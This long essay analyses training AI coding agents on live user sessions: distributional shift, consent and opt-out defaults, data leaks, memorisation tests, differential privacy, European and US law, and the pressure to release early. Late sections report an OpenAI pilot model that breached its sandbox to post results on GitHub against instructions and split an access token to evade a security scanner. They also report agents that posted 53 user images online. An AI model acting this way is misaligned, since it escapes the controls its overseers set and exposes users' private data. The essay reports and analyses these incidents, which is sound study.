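In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied whether learning systems can come to exploit changes they cause in the distribution of their own inputs. The paper calls such changes auto-induced distributional shift. The researchers built simple tests in which a system that pursues only its immediate reward should ignore a chance to make its future inputs more favourable. Some systems took the chance once the researchers added an outer loop that repeatedly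 copied the best performers.

In a simulated recommendation service, the outer training loop improved performance partly by changing which users came and what interested them. In the simple tests, regularly moving learners between environments removed the incentive to alter an environment, because a learner no longer benefited from the changes it had caused. These were all toy environments, so the results show that the effect can happen but not how often it happens in products.

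A company that chooses between checkpoints by their results with live users runs an outer loop of this kind. If one checkpoint drives dissatisfied people away, its average result among the remaining users may rise, and the company may keep it for that reason. Engagement per active user, one of the measures Meta used for its AI characters, has this weakness. The company can avoid the error by counting everyone it assigned to each checkpoint, including people who left.

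Usage data is consistent with this kind of feedback but could have other explanations. People who had used Claude for at least six months had a success rate about 5 percentage points higher than newer users, and about 3 points higher on the same kinds of task. They may have learned to use it better, or the people it served badly may have stopped using it. Anthropic acknowledges this survivorship bias, which arises because its data doesn't include people who signed up a year earlier and then left.

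Tasks have changed as well. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent deploying and running software grew from 14% to 21%. Better models, more skilled users and new kinds of user could each have caused these shifts.

### Training for one population on purpose

Cursor sees training on a particular group as a benefit. Jackson and colleagues plan tailored versions of Composer, and argue that live training "naturally supports this kind of specialization" because it learns from the people who will use the result. In the invented example, one version that acts at once for early users and another that asks first for later users would together average 0.73 with the future mix, the same as a single agent that could tell the groups apart.

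This answers the objection when each version serves only the people who trained it. It doesn't apply to Cursor's published results, which come from Auto, a setting that serves a broad mix of customers. Each specialised version also needs enough data of its own, and live training already requires large batches even when everyone's sessions go into one model.

An organisation also has its own early and late adopters. The engineers who kept using Copilot CLI at Microsoft tended to be the busiest, so a version trained on their reactions might suit them better than it suits colleagues who write code only occasionally. Specialisation makes each group of users smaller and its members more alike, but the company still has to check which users in each group supply the data.

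### Evidence from deployed agents

Nobody seems to have published a study showing that live training made a deployed agent better for its early users and worse for later ones. Existing studies describe who uses agents but don't test how training on those users affects everyone else.

Some evidence suggests that any harm is modest. In Claude Code sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time and people in other occupations 29%, a gap that held steady over seven months. An agent with mostly technical users can therefore serve other people almost as well. But these people had chosen to use a coding agent, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using people's reactions as training data. GitHub's experience with Microsoft employees also suggests that data from a narrow group can improve a product, although GitHub gives no separate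 results for different kinds of user.

Live data can lose its value quickly. For example, Meta's preference model for AI characters became much less accurate within a month. Changes in the characters' own responses may explain part of that drop, and the model judged chat responses rather than acting as an agent.

A company with a live loop could test for the harm by comparing checkpoints from before and after live training, and reporting the results separately by users' expertise and sign-up date. An overall average can hide a loss for one group. For example, the 2.28% improvement in the rate of kept edits that Cursor measured for Composer could combine a 3% gain for 90% of users with a 4.2% loss for the rest, if both groups started from the same rate. To learn about people who haven't adopted the agent yet, the company would have to recruit some to use both versions on their own work.

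## Have the people in the data agreed to its use?

Opt-outs and business contracts skew the data that a live loop learns from, but they also let people refuse to take part. It is less clear what the remaining people have agreed to. An agent's records also describe many people who were never asked because they have never used the product.

### What an agent's record holds

A chat log mostly contains what the user chose to type or attach, but a deployment trajectory also contains what the agent opened. In the library session, the developer typed one request about a failing test. The agent might also have read a settings file with the database password, a change history with her colleagues' email addresses, and test data copied from real borrowers. The developer can agree to the use of her own request, but not on behalf of the borrowers, who don't know the agent exists.

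An agent can also collect far more data than its task requires. In July 2026, a security researcher found that Grok Build, a coding assistant from SpaceX's AI unit, SpaceXAI, was sending customers' entire code repositories to company storage. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) describes a test in which Grok Build uploaded 5.1 gigabytes for a task that needed 192 kilobytes, about 26,000 times as much. Willison (2026) quotes a user who ran the tool in their home directory and saw it upload login keys, a password manager's database, documents and photos.

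SpaceXAI said it had respected users' choice to disable uploads, but that its early beta retained data by default unless a customer had a zero-retention agreement. It changed that default, promised to delete everything uploaded so far, and published the program's source code. Outsiders can now check what the program sends, but not what the company's servers have kept. These reports are about data collection and don't establish that SpaceXAI trained on the files.

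Companies' rules often depend on how material reached the agent. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* excludes from training raw content from connectors, which let Claude read services such as Google Drive, unless someone copies that content into the conversation. But it includes data collected through Claude for Chrome, which works in the user's browser. A borrower's letter may therefore stay out of the training data if Claude fetches it through a connector, but enter the data if Claude reads it in a browser tab.

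GitHub makes a similar distinction for private code. It doesn't train on private repositories "at rest", a phrase it says it chose deliberately. But when a developer uses Copilot in a private repository, the code Copilot processes can enter the training data unless she has opted out.

### What the companies' terms allow

Anthropic introduced its current rules in August 2025. According to Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), existing users had until October 8 to accept the new terms and decide whether their data could be used for training. After that, they had to choose before they could continue using Claude. Cursor uses a setting called Privacy Mode, described in its *Data Use & Privacy Overview*. The table covers individual accounts. The Google row gives the terms introduced in September 2025, and the Cursor row gives those of June 2026.

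| Product | How training is switched on or off | What the company may use | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, including Claude Code on personal plans | User must choose | Whole conversations, coding sessions, Claude for Chrome data | Raw connector content, incognito chats, commercial accounts |
| GitHub Copilot Free, Pro and Pro+ | On since April 24, 2026, unless the user opts out | Prompts, suggestions, nearby code, file names, ratings | Business and Enterprise accounts, private repositories at rest |
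| ChatGPT | On unless the user turns off "Improve the model for everyone" | Prompts, responses, images and files | Business, Enterprise, Edu and API data, unless the organisation opts in |
| Google's Gemini app | On unless the user turns off "Keep Activity" | Chats and a sample of uploaded files | Workspace business accounts |
| Cursor, now Grok Build | User chooses Privacy Mode on or off | With the mode off: code, prompts and editor actions | With the mode on: all customer data |

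Anthropic also keeps records for up to five years if the user allows training, compared with 30 days otherwise. The 2025 change covered only new or resumed sessions, so a developer who returned to an old coding session brought it under the new rules.

Anthropic may still train on some conversations from users who have turned training off. It may use conversations that it flags for safety review to train the models that enforce its rules. If a user clicks thumbs up or down, Anthropic stores the entire conversation for up to five years and may train on it. Its list of training data sources includes feedback as a separate item from conversations whose users opted in. A developer who has refused training but clicks thumbs down on the receipt function may therefore give Anthropic the whole session to train on, along with her complaint.

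Heise's *Only with opt-out* (2026) notes that Copilot exempts students and teachers with free Pro accounts, as well as business accounts. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) told users in March that GitHub may share the data with affiliates, including its parent company, Microsoft. GitHub says it won't pass the data to independent model providers.

### What the sale of Cursor changed

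SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on August 14, 2026. Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* that the product took the name Grok Build on November 30, a name previously used for SpaceXAI's own coding assistant. The renamed product kept Cursor's harness, the software that connects the model to its tools.

The promise not to train on data from users with Privacy Mode on still seems to apply after the sale. In August, yu-iskw asked on Cursor's forum, in *Privacy and Term of Use of Grok Bot with Cursor account*, which rules applied to a new SpaceXAI agent that Cursor customers could use. The reply was that Cursor's settings applied, and that Privacy Mode prevented training by Cursor or any model provider, including xAI, SpaceXAI's earlier name.

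For users with the mode off, Cursor already had permission to store and train on their code. The sale to SpaceX changed who controls those records. Cursor had said in its Slack app directory listing that it might use such data to improve its product "but never for third-party training". SpaceX, a third party at the time, now owns Cursor.

Cursor also rewrote its terms a month before the sale closed. A footnote in the June version barred Cursor from sharing data with model providers if the user's account predated October 15, 2025. *Cursor Data Use & Privacy Overview* (2026), from ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in companies' terms, found that by July 16 Cursor had removed the footnote and added SpaceXAI to the providers whose policies users should read. The overview's machine-written summary counts the footnote as a lost protection. However, an earlier version of the summary indicates that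 Cursor had also removed the statement about sharing that the footnote limited, so the edit alone doesn't prove that older accounts lost anything.

Penn (2026) argued in *Warning* that the buyer could lawfully take over existing user data without new consent, and advised people without enterprise contracts to request deletion before the deal closed. Penn is not a lawyer, but the transfer would be ordinary. Anthropic's policy, for example, also allows personal data to be passed on in a merger.

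The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* describes concern inside Cursor in the weeks before the August launch of the new agent, Grok Bot. Cursor and SpaceX had been working together on model training since April. Neither company appears to have said publicly whether SpaceX trains its own models on sessions that Cursor recorded before the sale.

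### Notice, switches and defaults

Companies argue that users know about the training, can refuse it, and benefit from it. GitHub announced its change 30 days ahead, honored earlier opt-outs from data collection, and lets users who opt out keep every feature. OpenAI's *Clear privacy choices, with protections built in* tells users that they are in control of their data. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, accepts part of this argument in *How to Opt Out of AI Tools or Training* (2026), which agrees that AI tools tend to become more accurate and useful as they train on more information.

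EFF objects that many tools collect data by default and says people should always be able to opt out of training. A switch is also weak evidence of consent if few people notice it. The Verge reported in August 2025 that Anthropic's pop-up had a prominent button for accepting the new terms and a smaller training switch already set to on. A user who clicked the button to get back to work would have agreed to training, perhaps without noticing the switch. Cursor asks about training at sign-up, but Martisiute (2026) admits in *Cursor AI Privacy Settings Guide* to having allowed it by accident.

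Experiments outside AI show that defaults can strongly affect whether people consent. Johnson, Bellman and Lohse (2002), in *Defaults, Framing and Privacy*, asked people whether they wanted to hear about further health surveys. 48% agreed when they had to tick a box to agree, while 96% counted as agreeing when they had to tick a box to refuse. Half of the apparent consent in the second case therefore came from the form's default. A default can also keep willing people from agreeing, so 48% may understate how many were willing.

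Opting out can be very rare. *Consumer Privacy Choice in Online Advertising* (Johnson, Shriver and Du, 2020) found that users who had opted out through the advertising industry's AdChoices programme accounted for only 0.23% of American ad impressions. By contrast, more than half of Cursor's users had Privacy Mode on, according to a company statement that a customer quoted in *Grok-Code-Fast-1 Data Retention/Training Policy (Free Period)*.

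The two figures aren't directly comparable. Programmers may guard their code more carefully than most people guard their browsing history, and a team's setting applies to all its members, so some of Cursor's users didn't choose the mode themselves. But the gap fits the survey result, since Cursor asks people at sign-up and AdChoices makes them find the setting. A company could measure the effect by randomly varying the default for new accounts, then publish how many people in each group allowed training.

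Even someone who deliberately agrees to share data may not have the right to share it. A programmer who clicks "allow" on a personal plan may be sharing an employer's code. WSU's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* (2026) forbids staff to use personal Copilot plans with the university's code unless they have turned training off and obtained written approval. In the library example, the code belongs to one party and the email addresses to others, while the borrowers' records describe people who have no account and so cannot opt out.

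### The 53 images

In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had posted 53 images from ChatGPT users on image-hosting sites. The agents had sent the images from the company's internal training and testing systems, according to *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents* (Mills, 2026). The links were not publicly listed, but presumably anyone with a link could open the image.

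The users had not opted out of training. OpenAI said it removes account details before training and then runs a version of its Privacy Filter, which takes out names, contact details and account numbers. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites* that the company called the posting "not an appropriate use of this data" and said it couldn't link the images back to accounts. By then the hosting sites had removed most of the images, and OpenAI was trying to get the rest taken down.

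OpenAI declined to say whether the images showed real people or when the agents had posted them. The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI investigates rogue AI agents after ChatGPT user images leaked*, which carries a Reuters report, cites three people familiar with the company's practices who said that personal details might survive the anonymisation and leak while a model works. For example, removing the uploader's name from a photograph doesn't remove a face, a street sign or a letter on the table.

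The training data isn't linked to user accounts, which protects users from curious employees and from anyone who steals the data. But it also means OpenAI can't contact the people whose images it exposed. A public notice reaches some of them, but they can't tell from it whether their own picture is among the 53. People who appear in someone else's upload are even less likely to find out.

OpenAI could message everyone whose data was eligible for training, but that would alarm a vast number of people over 53 images. It could also let users submit a picture and compare it with digital fingerprints of the leaked files, although a simple match would miss heavily edited images. For future data, a company could replace account names with random codes and give the key to a separate team, which would use it only to notify people or delete their data. However, attackers would then have a reason to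 steal the key.

### Removing people from the data and from the weights

De-identification works best on details with a predictable form, such as email addresses and card numbers. Suppose that a filter catches 99% of personal details and that a trajectory contains 50 of them. If the filter's mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one detail survives is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 40%. Long agent sessions therefore need much better filters than short chats. Context can also identify someone even after a filter removes every name. For example, if the code for a public library's website has a comment that mentions the town, few people other than the library's developer could have written it.

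Whether the model is trained to reproduce private text depends on the training method. The policy gradient acts only on what the agent wrote, so a password the agent read but didn't write is part of the context, not a training target. But if the agent copied the password into a command, a high reward would make the model more likely to produce that exact text. Methods that imitate users' corrections, as Echo does, also train the model to reproduce what the user typed.

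#### Testing for memorised text

Anthropic says that its models don't store text like a database, and that removing duplicates before training can make them less likely to reproduce training text. Models can still memorise passages. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) spent about $200 on queries to ChatGPT and recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages of its training data word for word.

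A company can measure this risk by planting random strings in the training data, a method that Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2019) describe in *The Secret Sharer*. After training, testers rank all possible strings by how probable the model finds them. The planted string's exposure is

log₂(number of possible strings) − log₂(rank of the planted string).

With a million possible codes, a planted code ranked first has an exposure of about 20, which means the model has memorised it. One ranked 500,000th has an exposure of 1, about what chance would give. The test can reveal that a training method leaks, but real passwords may still leak even if the planted ones have low exposure, because they may appear more often or in different settings.

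#### Differential privacy

Differential privacy offers a mathematical limit instead of a test. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in one person's data, and let M be the training procedure, which involves some randomness. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ.

If ε is 0.1 and δ is negligible, adding a person's data can make any result at most about 1.1 times as likely, so someone who studies the finished weights can learn little about whether that person took part.

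To achieve this, the company limits the length of each person's contribution to an update to C, then adds random noise. If the noise on each weight has a standard deviation of C, the total noise in a model with a billion weights has a length of about √1,000,000,000 × C, or 31,600C. Averaged over 10,000 people, the noise is still 3.2C long, while the useful part of the update can be no longer than C. With 33 million people, the noise would shrink to about 0.001C. Popular products can therefore use this protection more easily than small ones. The limit on contributions also reduces the effect of an attacker's votes.

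Frequent updates weaken the privacy protection. A company that produces a checkpoint every five hours makes 1,752 updates a year. If each update has an ε of 0.01 and uses the same developer's data, the ε values add up to about 17.5. That gives the developer almost no protection, because including their data could change the probability of a given result by a factor of up to e^17.5, or about 40 million. A tighter calculation gives a total ε of about 2.4, or a factor of 11, if the company adds one in a million to δ.

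The guarantee also covers only the unit that the company chooses. If the company limits each user's contribution, the guarantee is five times as loose for a borrower whose name appears in five developers' records. Differential privacy applies to the model's weights, not the stored records, so it would not have stopped an agent with access to the 53 images from posting them.

#### Deleting data after training

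Deleting a record keeps it out of later training, but it doesn't reverse the changes the record has already made to the weights. Anthropic says it won't use deleted conversations for future training. According to MPG ONE, a website that summarises Anthropic's terms, opting out of training likewise doesn't affect training runs that have already started or models already released. In its guidance on personal data, Anthropic also warns that people's rights over training data "are limited" and that acting on their requests is complex.

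OpenAI's *Privacy Designed With Intelligence* offers to remove verifiable personal data from the model's outputs. This can stop ChatGPT from repeating someone's address, but that is different from removing the address's influence on the model's weights.

The surest way to remove that influence is to return to a checkpoint from before the data entered and train again without it. For Composer, as with a poisoned session discovered late, that could mean replacing more than a hundred versions. Even then, some influence would remain in the data, because later trajectories partly reflect users' reactions to agents that had learned from the deleted session. Faster methods, known as unlearning, adjust the existing weights so that the model behaves as though it had never been trained on the data. These methods take less compute, but their results are hard to verify because a model that no longer repeats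 a fact for one prompt may still repeat it for another.

### The legal basis in Europe and the United States

European law doesn't always require consent. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company can instead rely on its legitimate interests if it needs the data and people's interests don't outweigh the company's. OpenAI's European privacy policy says that the company also de-identifies personal data "so that it no longer identifies you" and uses the result. The GDPR doesn't apply to the result if the process is thorough enough to make that description accurate.

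The European Data Protection Board, which brings together national privacy regulators, explained how these rules apply to AI models in Opinion 28/2024. The Board rejected the idea that a model is anonymous just because it consists of numbers. To treat a model as anonymous, the company has to show that the chance of extracting personal data from it, or of obtaining that data through ordinary queries, is insignificant. Memorisation tests are one way to show this.

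To rely on legitimate interests, the company must name a lawful and specific interest, show that less intrusive data wouldn't serve it, and weigh it against the rights of the people in the data. On the second step, a company has a weaker claim to need customers' sessions if simulated practice tasks can provide most of its coding agent's improvement, which is disputed. The third step depends partly on what people reasonably expect. A developer who has read GitHub's notice may expect Copilot to learn from her edits, but a library's borrowers would not expect records of their fines to help train it.

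The Board also suggested safeguards that could change the outcome, including an unconditional right to opt out and a reasonable delay between collecting data and training on it, so that people have time to object. A loop that produces a new checkpoint from sessions collected a few hours earlier leaves people almost no time to do so. If a company has trained on data unlawfully, regulators can order corrections, up to the deletion of the dataset or the model.

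Two later developments partly favour companies. In September 2025, in *EDPS v SRB*, the EU's Court of Justice held that coded data isn't necessarily personal data for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify anyone, though it remains personal data for a company that holds the key. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed to write into the GDPR that developing AI can count as a legitimate interest, while giving people an unconditional right to object. Neither development would help people who don't know that the data includes them.

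The United States has no general federal privacy law of this kind. Instead, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acts against unfair or deceptive practices, which include breaking a promise about data. In 2021, it made the photo app Everalbum delete face-recognition models built with users' photos, after alleging that the company had misled people about how it used their photos. In 2023, it accused the genetic-testing company 1Health of changing its privacy policy retroactively without properly notifying customers whose data it already held. In February 2024, FTC staff warned that companies that quietly rewrite their terms to allow AI training might be breaking the law.

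GitHub and Anthropic avoided the clearest version of this problem by announcing their changes and applying them to later use. Cursor's older records are a harder case. When Facebook bought WhatsApp in 2014, an FTC official wrote to both companies that WhatsApp's privacy promises would still bind them after the sale. On that view, SpaceX can acquire Cursor's data without asking each user, but it takes on Cursor's promises about that data, including the June footnote for as long as it applied.

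### Agreeing to be a test subject

The live loop also uses people by giving them new checkpoints and measuring how they react. The switches in the table control what a company does with records, but turning one off doesn't by itself keep a user on an older, better-tested version. A developer with Privacy Mode on may contribute nothing to training and still receive the latest checkpoint. At Composer's pace, she could work with three versions in an eight-hour day.

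Supporters of live tests can reply that every software update is a sort of experiment, and that a controlled comparison at least shows whether the update did harm. Without one, a company would give everybody the new version and learn less. But many people object to such comparisons. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies with 5,873 participants, who often rated a randomised test of two policies as less appropriate than imposing either policy on everyone. Objections to live tests therefore don't always reflect a greater risk.

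Testing a new checkpoint on users can be riskier when the model is an agent, because a bad checkpoint can delete a file or send a message before anyone notices. A chat model can also do harm during a test, even if users like it, as GPT-4o's flattering update showed. US rules on human-subjects research mostly cover work that the federal government funds or regulates, so a company's tests of its own products usually need no outside ethics review.

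A company could ask for this consent separately by making a stable version the default and offering a frequently updated one to volunteers. It could show users the checkpoint number, let them return to the previous version, and prevent new checkpoints from taking actions that are hard to undo. But volunteers would probably be more experienced and more tolerant of mistakes than other users, so asking everyone properly would mean training on data from an even less typical group.

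## Does the need for user data bring releases forward?

A company that tests checkpoints on its customers has to decide when the first one is good enough to release. It has many reasons to release early, including revenue and pressure from competitors. Critics of the live-use loop make a narrower claim, that user data is valuable enough to make companies release some agents before they are ready when they would otherwise have waited. Evidence for this claim has to show that the need for data led to an earlier release, not only that AI companies race or value the data.

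The need for user data plausibly brings releases forward, because that data exists only after a release. A company can buy demonstrations and build simulations in advance, but it can't observe how customers react to an agent until they have it.

### A release decision in numbers

In this invented example, an agent has a 5% chance of causing 100 units of harm, and another month of testing would cut the chance to 2%. Waiting would reduce the expected harm to society from 5 units to 2, a reduction of 3. The company bears only 40% of any harm, through refunds, lawsuits and lost customers, so waiting would reduce its own expected loss by 1.2 units.

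Waiting also costs the company a month's sales. If those sales are worth 1, the company waits. But if getting user data a month sooner is worth another 0.5, releasing immediately is worth 1.5, so the company doesn't wait.

More generally, let S be the value of a month's sales, D the value of having the data a month sooner, L the expected harm that waiting prevents, and φ the share of harm that the company bears. The data changes the decision only when

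S < φL < S + D.

The company would release even without the data if a month's sales were worth 2, and would wait even with the data if they were worth 0.5. The company also waits if it is liable for more than a certain share of the harm, and the data raises that share from a third to a half.

Waiting also has a downside for society, because users go a month without the agent. Even if the company's 1.5 counts as a gain to society, waiting is better unless users lose more than 1.5. D may be much smaller than the total value of the data, because a company that waits a month still gets its users afterwards.

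### Models of data and of racing

*Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2020) models two firms that compete on price over an unlimited number of periods. A product is worth s + f(N) to customers, where s is its value without any data and f(N) is the value added by what the firm has learned from N earlier periods of sales. This added value eventually stops growing. In each period, one firm wins all the customers and gets their data.

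Once both firms have reached their ceilings, the better one earns the difference in value in every period. Its future profits are worth

lead / (1 − δ),

where δ is the value today of one unit of money in the next period. If a period is a month and δ is 0.99, a permanent lead of 0.005 a month is worth 0.5. The data in the release example could therefore matter even if it improved the agent only slightly, provided that the improvement lasted. Firms in the model will sell below cost to win such a lead. They choose prices and not release dates, but the same motive could lead a company to accept the costs of an early release.

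In the two basic versions of the model, where firms learn either from all customers together or from each one separately, competition produces the best outcome for society, even when prices are below cost. This result doesn't justify releasing a risky agent, because the model includes no harm to outsiders and assumes that everyone has complete information. In the release example, the company's choice differs from the one that is best for society because other people bear most of the harm.

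Hagiu and Wright also find that firms may subsidise customers less if they expect a law to make them share data with rivals. By the same reasoning, such a law might weaken the motive to release early. In *Is knowledge power?*, a later article for the consultancy Oxera, Hagiu and Wright caution that learning from data doesn't guarantee a lasting barrier to competitors.

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the pressure from rivals but does not include user data. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI. Its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster, which is worth 0 to every team. A team values its own success at 1 and a rival's at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams.

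Suppose that no team knows how capable it or any other team is. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more than losing. But it also adds a risk of ε in the one case in n where it would have won anyway. These effects balance when se/μ = 1/n, which gives

s = μ / (en),

up to a maximum of 1. With μ and e both equal to 1, the chance of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Halving the enmity between two teams removes the risk entirely. Information makes matters worse: if two fully hostile teams each know their own capability, the risk rises from 50% to about 67%.

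Data can be added to this model by assuming that cutting safety allows an earlier release and that data from the release increases the resulting lead by a quarter. Two hostile teams would then choose s = 0.5/1.25 = 0.4, and the chance of disaster would rise from 50% to 60%. Data would therefore intensify an existing race. The model assumes a single prize and a disaster that hurts the responsible team as much as anyone else. A company with a coding agent, however, competes for customers every month and can leave others to bear much of the harm.

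### Releasing early to learn about a system

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* argues that early releases can make AI safer. OpenAI now expects AI to develop through a series of gradually more useful systems, each of which can teach developers how to make the next one safe. On this view, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety", and the company calls its practice iterative deployment. If powerful AI instead arrived in one sudden leap, developers would have reason to treat every earlier system with great caution, as OpenAI did when it initially withheld its model GPT-2.

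The argument works best for small releases. Suppose the harm from the agent in the release example is proportional to its number of users. A one-month pilot with 1% of users then has an expected harm of 0.05. If the pilot reveals faults that ordinary testing misses, and fixing them lowers the risk of the full release to 1%, the total expected harm is 1.05, compared with 2 after a month of testing without users.

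OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes problems found in a limited internal pilot of a model that works alone for long periods. In one session, the model was told to post its results only to Slack, the company's messaging system, but the benchmark's instructions were to post them on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and then posted the results publicly on GitHub. In another session, it split an access token into two pieces to get it past a security scanner.

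OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed these behaviours. OpenAI paused access, turned the incidents into new tests, and trained the model to remember instructions better during long sessions. It also added a monitor that reviews whole trajectories, because steps that each look acceptable can together produce a result the user wouldn't approve of. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier problem cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access.

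The episode is good evidence that real use reveals problems that tests miss. But it happened inside OpenAI, so it supports a trial with staff more directly than a release to customers. It also shows that harm isn't always proportional to the number of users. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub post, but other people had already seen the method and used it in their own entries.

Learning about a system also takes much less data than training on its use. If a fault appears in one session in 1,000, then 3,000 sessions have a 95% chance of showing it at least once. A pilot with 1,000 people could supply that many sessions in a few days, whereas Composer's loop uses billions of tokens for each update. The safety argument therefore supports a small pilot, but live training gives a company a reason to reach as many users as possible.

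According to Fortune (2025), Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, argued that the company's account of iterative deployment subtly favours release unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. But OpenAI also says in that account that it may restrict releases, for instance by limiting a future model to trusted users or by releasing tools the model has developed instead of the model itself.

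### Why companies released agents early

Anthropic and OpenAI have been open about releasing agents that weren't yet reliable. In October 2024, Anthropic let developers try a version of Claude that could operate a computer by looking at the screen, moving the cursor and typing. Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) calls the feature error-prone and says Anthropic released it "early for feedback from developers". Three months later, OpenAI released Operator, an agent that works in a web browser. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) says a limited audience would help the company "learn quickly", and OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) warns that the underlying model was not yet reliable in every situation.

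Anthropic began a trial of its own browser agent in August 2025 because, according to its *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, internal tests couldn't reproduce the full variety of real browsing and other companies' browser agents were already appearing.

| Release | Known weakness | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's computer use | Scored 14.9% on OSWorld, a test of computer tasks | Developers, with advice to start with low-risk tasks |
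| Operator | Scored 38.1% on OSWorld, compared with 72.4% for people | Pro subscribers in the United States |
| Claude for Chrome pilot | 11.2% of test attacks succeeded, even with new defences | 1,000 subscribers |

These cases are the closest public evidence for the critics' claim, because each company knew of serious weaknesses and gave learning from users as a reason to release. But what companies learn from users can include bug reports and new kinds of attack as well as training data. Anthropic released Claude's computer use to developers on commercial accounts, which it generally excludes from training. Operator fits the claim better, because OpenAI could train on users' sessions unless they opted out. Anthropic also said it would use what it learned from the Chrome pilot to teach future models. None of these announcements indicates that the company would have waited if it hadn't wanted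 the data.

By December 2025, about four months after the pilot began, subscribers on every paid plan could use a beta version of Anthropic's Chrome agent. General availability came about a year after the pilot began, once Anthropic had trained its models on a growing library of attacks, some of them found by monitoring real use. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that a new, harder set of attacks succeeded 17.6% of the time against an older model, Opus 4.5, without added safeguards. With the full safeguards, none succeeded against Opus 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5. Anthropic gave many subscribers access while it was still strengthening the defences, but waited for better defences before the general release.

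GitHub, by contrast, began selling Copilot in 2022 and later trained on Microsoft employees' sessions before turning to the public's. It also planned to add its own employees' data. This order suggests that a company can get useful training data from its staff before it involves customers. But few companies have tens of thousands of engineers, as Microsoft does, and a start-up with a small staff has more reason to seek data from its customers.

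### Shortened tests and delayed models

Reports of hurried testing mostly attribute it to competition. Testers had six months with GPT-4 but only days with o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025, according to a Financial Times investigation summarised in The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. People involved said OpenAI wanted to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. One tester called the change "reckless" in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. When OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o the same month as o3, it relied on users' approval in A/B tests and did not cite a need for data.

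Companies have also held models back, even though this meant going without users' data. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might reach its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity risk. *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed this two weeks later and called for stronger safeguards during development and before release. Fortune (2026) reported that the release was already a few weeks late and that only a small group of testers would have full access to Astra's cybersecurity capabilities at first.

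Some staff doubt that this restraint will last. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen people who described internal debates at the two companies. Both companies have much stronger models than they have released, and employees fear that executives will choose profit over safety. Anthropic replied that it may slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

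These delays are consistent with the release calculation, in which preventing a large enough harm outweighs both sales and data. User data is more likely to change the decision for an ordinary product, where the expected harm is smaller and the company may never have to explain its choice.

### Tesla and Waymo

Self-driving cars offer a longer record of two contrasting approaches. In October 2020, Tesla began letting selected customers test software that steers on city streets, with the driver responsible for supervising it. By the end of 2022, any buyer in North America could use it. Waymo, which started as a Google project in 2009, also opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, after using trained safety drivers and then carrying a limited group of passengers.

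Tesla released partial automation early, and in February 2023 it recalled about 363,000 cars to update the software, after US regulators found that it could drive through stop signs without fully stopping and go straight from turn-only lanes. Tesla also valued its customers' data. In a 2016 plan, its chief executive Elon Musk estimated that regulators around the world would want about 6 billion miles of experience, and said Tesla's fleet was providing 3 million miles a day. But he said the main reason for releasing partial automation early was that a driver who used it properly was already safer than one driving without it.

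Comparing Tesla with Waymo can't isolate the effect of data. Tesla sells cars that people drive almost anywhere and relies mainly on cameras, while Waymo runs taxis in areas it has mapped and also uses lidar, which measures distance with lasers. A Tesla customer is supposed to catch the software's mistakes, so an early release carries a different risk from sending out a car with no driver. Tesla also had a financial reason to widen access, because customers had paid for the software in advance and the wider release let Tesla record $324 million of that money as revenue in the last quarter of 2022.

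Tesla could also collect some data in what it calls shadow mode, where the software runs in the background while a person drives, and the company compares the software's decisions with the driver's. A coding-agent company could similarly record how developers work without an agent. These recordings would provide examples to imitate, but they wouldn't show how people respond to the agent's own mistakes.

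No public document seems to show that a company released an AI agent earlier than it otherwise would have in order to collect user data. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because companies rarely publish their internal reasoning, and this reason would be awkward to admit.

### What "ready" means for a five-hour checkpoint

In the Composer cycle that Jackson and colleagues describe, the company has to decide whether a new version is ready several times a day, rather than once every few months. Data collection, training and testing all have to fit into five hours.

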